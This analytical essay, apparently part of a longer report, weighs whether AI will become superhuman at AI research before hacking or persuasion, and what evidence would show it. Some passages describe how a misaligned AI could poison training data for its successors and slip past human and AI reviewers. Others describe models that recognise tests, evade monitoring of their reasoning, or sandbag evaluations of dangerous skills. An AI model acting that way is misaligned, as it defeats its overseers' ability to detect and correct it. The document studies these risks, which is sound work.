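The developer could choose which skill its automated researchers worked on next. It could have them build an AI that was better at hacking, using practice computers, or at persuasion, using paid volunteers. For skills like these, the developer would partly decide how long the gap lasted. A cautious developer might put off building a superhuman persuader, but a rival with the same research skill could build one anyway.

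The company could also make a lot of money without its AI gaining any new skill. If its researchers cut the cost of running a model to a tenth, the company could serve the same customers with a tenth of the chips and use the rest for research, and its lead over rivals would grow.

But during the gap, the company would still depend on its suppliers, its staff and the government, any of which could stop it. It couldn't use a better training method to defend a data centre, win a court case or keep the electricity on. Its advantage would be most dangerous if it stayed secret until the company had turned it into hacking skill, money or political influence.

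An AI with its own aims would depend on the same things, but it would also be building its successors, an opportunity that a superhuman persuader or hacker might not have. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, could "poison" its successors' development. For example, it could slip in training data that made the next model share its aims, then wait for that model to acquire the skills the first system lacked.

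People would have trouble catching this by reading the AI's work. Lermen estimates that 10,000 fast AI agents would write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full-time would get through about 100 million words, or roughly one part in 10,000. Other AIs could check the rest, if the company could trust them. The AI would have to get past those checks too, so research skill alone wouldn't be quite enough, but knowing how AI systems work and how people test them would help it a lot.

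Outsiders might also discover the gap late. Companies use their newest models internally first, and Chan and colleagues say that a company could automate much of its research without anybody outside seeing it. If the gap lasted eight months and the government took five to learn about it, officials would have three months left to act.

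## What would count as evidence for or against AI research coming first?

A government that wants to notice such a gap in time has to decide beforehand what to look for. An observation is informative only if it is more likely under one order of AI's skills than under another. Another record score on a coding benchmark won't help much, because nearly every view about that order predicts one.

### Four hypotheses

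In each hypothesis below, AI counts as superhuman at a skill once it can do the whole job better than the best human teams, without human help. Beating champion debaters in one text conversation wouldn't qualify as superhuman persuasion, nor would winning a contest to tune a small model qualify as superhuman AI research. Each hypothesis also requires a minimum lead of six months, which is an arbitrary choice.

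The *research alone* hypothesis is that AI becomes superhuman at AI R&D at least six months before it becomes superhuman at hacking, persuasion, strategy or any other power-relevant capability. If it is true, research taste will improve much faster than other kinds of judgement in 2027 and 2028. AI companies will let AI choose the next experiments while security experts still have to direct AI's hardest attacks and campaign managers still plan better than AI does.

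In the *software group* scenario, AI becomes superhuman at hacking and AI R&D within six months of each other, in either order, and at persuasion and strategy later. Research taste would then soon catch up with hacking, probably because better planning and reliability help with both. The skills still behind at the end of 2028 would be those that depend on laboratories, voters or other sources of slow feedback.

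In the *another skill* scenario, AI becomes superhuman at persuasion, hacking or something else more than six months before it becomes superhuman at AI R&D, though AI R&D still comes before most other capabilities. AI would then probably keep writing excellent research code through 2028 without learning to judge what is worth researching. Meanwhile, it might run a fundraising drive, or a long attack on a defended network, better than any human team.

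In the *research last* scenario, AI masters AI R&D only after, or together with, all the other skills that people use through a computer. This would happen because research needs all those other skills, including planning, budgeting and coordinating a team, as Erdil and Barnett argue. If so, any gain in research taste over the next two years should come with similar gains in business planning and other office work.

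AI already seems closer to superhuman at hacking than at AI research. That is evidence against *research alone*, but it fits both *software group* and *another skill*. Suppose AI becomes a superhuman hacker in June 2027. *Software group* is right if it becomes a superhuman researcher that October, and *another skill* is right if that takes until 2029. So the most useful evidence is how fast AI's research taste catches up with its hacking.

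### How much one observation should count

Suppose someone thinks *research alone* and *another skill* are equally likely. Then, in late 2027, an experiment finds that AI picks better research projects than top scientists do, but its plans for political campaigns still lose to those of professionals. If this result had a 60% chance under *research alone* and a 20% chance under *another skill*, it should triple the odds of *research alone* from 1:1 to 3:1, raising its probability from 50% to 75%. Someone who started at 20% would go from odds of 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%.

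A second result of the same strength would raise the probability from 75% to 90%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two tests of one model's taste, run by the same company on similar problems, would provide largely the same evidence, so the second would raise the probability by less.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the result was under the other hypotheses. Suppose all four hypotheses start at 25%, and the chance of the result is 60% under *research alone*, 50% under *software group*, 20% under *another skill* and 10% under *research last*. The probabilities then become about 43%, 36%, 14% and 7%. The result makes *research last* much less likely, but does little to distinguish *research alone* from *software group*.

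METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before was a good reason to expect superhuman AI research sooner. But it is much weaker evidence about whether AI research will come first, because faster general progress also brings hacking, persuasion and office work closer.

### Inside AI companies

The share of planning and experiment selection that AI completes without help would tell us more than its share of all research tasks. The overall share is the most obvious indicator, but it will keep rising under any of the hypotheses as long as so many of the tasks are engineering. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that this research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. If people still made most of the decisions about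 research direction at Anthropic in early 2028, that would be evidence for both *another skill* and *research last*.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could track. These include how often a company uses AI for high-stakes decisions, such as which model to train next, and what AI may do without asking for permission. If a company let AI allocate its chips, that would be stronger evidence that it trusts the AI's judgement than any test score. A company's refusal to do this would tell us less, because it might keep people in charge for safety reasons even if the AI had better judgement.

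For open-ended questions, outsiders depend mostly on a few small tests. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. The tasks included a cut-down version of the nanoGPT speedrun and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Gains on Sunlight would be better evidence of research taste than gains on the speedrun, where an agent can improve its time by tuning. But METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire.

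Anthropic measures research taste using 129 moments when a researcher was about to choose a poor next step. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If each moment counted once, luck alone would produce a change that large only about one time in thirty, so the improvement is probably real. But because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, even a mediocre adviser might do well, and the 64% doesn't show that the model has better taste than the researchers. A fair comparison would use moments chosen at random, including those when the researcher was right.

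The same article describes a safety project in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents' result is impressive, but people had already reduced the question to a number that the agents could raise. Such results are about as likely under *software group* as under *research alone*.

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time. Hours per project would be more useful here than shares of time, which are easy to misread. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of building and running experiments and 20 hours of choosing them. If AI makes the building and running ten times as fast, that work takes 8 hours and choosing still takes 20. Choosing has risen from 20% of the researcher's time to 71%, though AI hasn't helped with it. If AI later halves the time spent choosing, the share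 falls to 56%. A fall in the hours spent choosing would be a good sign that AI was acquiring taste.

Checking AI's work also takes time. The Decoder reports that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude. If people could safely stop reviewing AI's work, that would be evidence for every hypothesis in which AI research arrives soon.

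Spending is a rougher indicator. One of Chan and colleagues' measures is *capital share*, the part of research spending that goes on things like chips instead of staff. A lab that spends $9 billion on chips and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 90%. If it doubles its spending on chips, the share rises to about 95%, whether the new chips run automated researchers or bigger experiments. Outsiders would also need to know how the lab divides its computing power between the two.

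Hiring may be easier to interpret. If a company stopped hiring researchers but kept hiring salespeople, security staff and lobbyists, that would favour *research alone*. The reverse would favour *research last*. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start using public sources to estimate headcount and the use of computing power.

The most direct test would be a randomised trial. A company could assign research questions at random, some to AI alone and some to its best researchers without AI, then ask outside experts to judge the results without knowing who produced them. This would test something very close to the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher. Chan and colleagues list trials comparing people with AI, but warn that they take much more effort than surveys or ordinary tests.

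### Comparing different fields

To show that AI research comes first, researchers have to measure other skills too, preferably with the same models and at the same time. The length of software tasks that AI can do has doubled every 4.2 months, and the length of hacking tasks every 4.7 months. This is roughly what we would expect under *software group*, but nobody has a comparable trend for research taste, and the large persuasion experiments covered too few models to show one.

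Researchers could measure the trend in persuasion cheaply, because each paid conversation costs only a few pounds. They could also track long manipulations and campaign planning, but this would take more time and money. If persuasion scores stayed flat through several generations of models while research taste improved, the *another skill* scenario would become much less plausible, except for the version in which hacking comes first.

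The delay between an advance in AI research and gains in other skills would show whether the research is causing those gains. Suppose an AI invents a training method in March and its company uses the method in a new model in June. If that model is much better at hacking in June but no better at persuasion until the following May, the lag is three months for hacking and fourteen for persuasion. The company could confirm the cause by training two small models, one with the new method and one without, and testing both in each field.

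Long lags between AI research and skills outside software would support *research alone*, or *software group* if hacking kept pace with AI research. If persuasion and strategy improved without any advance from automated research, AI research would matter less as a cause of other capabilities, whichever skill came first. No company has published such measurements.

### The companies' own thresholds

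Cotra sets out the two conditions of Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic speedup. Anthropic must see, or expect, overall progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from more chips or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although Anthropic had said in August that the speedup was below 2. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the test. Cotra concludes from METR's wider assessment, published the same day as the review, that Anthropic has already met it.

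Anthropic's test measures how fast its models improve, whether people or AI do the work, so the company could pass it with agents that have no research taste if they helped people enough. Anthropic has also changed the test. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on an updated threshold for automating AI R&D, so outsiders can track the trend more consistently from the underlying figures than from the date Anthropic announces that it has crossed the threshold.

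OpenAI rates hacking and AI self-improvement separately, which makes its ratings more useful for comparing the two. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for hacking. Two months later, it followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, its first released model rated High for self-improvement, one level below Critical (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, cited in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

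These levels have quite different requirements. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Under the 2025 version of the company's framework, a model is High for self-improvement if it helps about as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. To be Critical, it would have to be a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. So OpenAI thinks its models can already do much of a hacker's job alone, but rates them as good assistants in research.

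GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released with Astra, is an even clearer case because it is Critical for hacking but below High for self-improvement. Such a model is plausibly about twice as likely under *software group* or *another skill* as under *research alone*. If *research alone* and either of the others started at even odds, this evidence would lower *research alone* to about 33%. The ratio shouldn't be much higher than two, because research could still overtake hacking before either is superhuman.

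Google DeepMind has one threshold for accelerating machine learning research and another for automating it. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting service, the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. In October, FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that DeepMind would report crossing at least one before the end of 2027. A month later, Lifland and colleagues thought some company would probably develop a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Both forecasts could be right, because DeepMind might not be the first company to develop one, and a company can cross a threshold without reporting it.

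### Why the same data persuades some experts and not others

At the workshop that Toner and colleagues organised, most people with strong opinions expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI R&D works.

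To use the odds from earlier, suppose AI's share of research tasks rises from 40% to 70% in 2027. Someone who thinks each obstacle in research can be overcome in much the same way as the last might consider this rise three times as likely if full automation is near as if it isn't. Someone who thinks the last 10% of the work is of a different kind would consider the rise equally likely either way. The rise should therefore make the first person much more confident that full automation is near, but it shouldn't change the second person's mind.

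People can disagree about whether even an apparently simple milestone has been reached. After OpenAI announced its automated research intern, FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that the announcement met a strict definition of the goal, mainly because of the word "autonomous".

Todd lists several explanations for an earlier burst of progress on benchmarks. The new model, Claude Mythos Preview, may have been larger, since it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. Models may have learned general skills for working as agents, in which case the faster pace should continue. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers far more productive, though Todd thought at the time that this was probably not the explanation. The explanation based on general skills would favour *software group* or *research last*, while a larger model is poor evidence for any order.

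Experts could make more progress by agreeing beforehand on which observations would help decide between their assumptions. People who expect a plateau could name the research task they think will be hardest to automate, and give a probability that AI will take it over by the end of 2027. Toner and colleagues say that outsiders still rely almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily, so checking such forecasts would require better data. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some measures confidentially and publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company pulling far ahead.

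### Misleading signs

Tests become less informative as models approach perfect scores. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so solving one more of them changes the success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points. AISI's hacking tests have the same problem. Once a model scores near the maximum on both sets of tests, its skills in the two fields look equal even if it is much better in one, which makes *software group* look better supported than it is.

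Companies also keep their best models to themselves for a time. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says they can run their AI with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can. If a company uses its best research model internally while selling a persuasive chatbot, the public will see AI's skill at persuasion first, even if its skill at research developed earlier.

Outsiders may also make the opposite mistake and think AI research came first when it didn't, because some skills are tested much more often than others. Suppose researchers test AI research skill every month and persuasion once a year. On average, they would detect superhuman research skill half a month after it arrives and superhuman persuasion six months after. Even if persuasion arrived five months earlier, the tests would typically detect research skill first. This is a serious risk now that OpenAI no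 longer tracks persuasion before release.

Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz worries that models might deliberately do badly on tests of biological skill. If a model held back only on tests of dangerous skills, those skills would look weaker relative to ordinary office work than they really were, which would give false support to *research last*.

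### Predictions and latest readings

The predictions are for 2027 and 2028, and the readings are from December 2026 or the latest date available.

| Indicator | *Research alone* | *Software group* | *Another skill* | *Research last* | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks AI does without help | Rapid rise, including planning | Rapid rise; planning catches up soon after hacking | Rises for engineering, stalls for planning | Rises no faster than in other office work | At OpenAI, 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks; very little planning |
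| Open-ended research questions | AI beats top researchers but fails at comparable work elsewhere | AI beats top researchers within six months of superhuman hacking | AI stays well below top researchers | Improves along with business and political planning | Two AI-written papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6; Claude's next step beat the researcher's in 64% of cases where the researcher went wrong |
| Researchers' hours spent choosing experiments | Fall soon | Fall soon after AI masters hacking | Hardly change | Fall only when other office jobs need fewer hours too | No regular figures |
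| Spending and hiring | Research hiring stops first | Research and security hiring slow together | Hiring slows first in the leading field | Research hiring continues longest | No regular figures |
| Rate of progress by field | Research taste improves fastest | Research taste catches up with hacking | Research taste falls behind the leading skill | Research taste and office skills improve together | Task length doubles every 4.2 months in software and 4.7 in hacking; no trend for taste or persuasion |
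| Company ratings | Self-improvement overtakes hacking | Self-improvement soon catches up with hacking | Self-improvement stays behind, if hacking leads | Self-improvement reaches its top level last | OpenAI: Critical for hacking, High for self-improvement. Google DeepMind: neither research threshold reached. Anthropic: "may imminently meet" its test |
| Lag from a research advance to gains elsewhere | At least six months before other skills become superhuman | Short for hacking, longer for persuasion and strategy | The leading skill doesn't wait for research | Little or none, because the skills improve together | Nobody has published a measurement |
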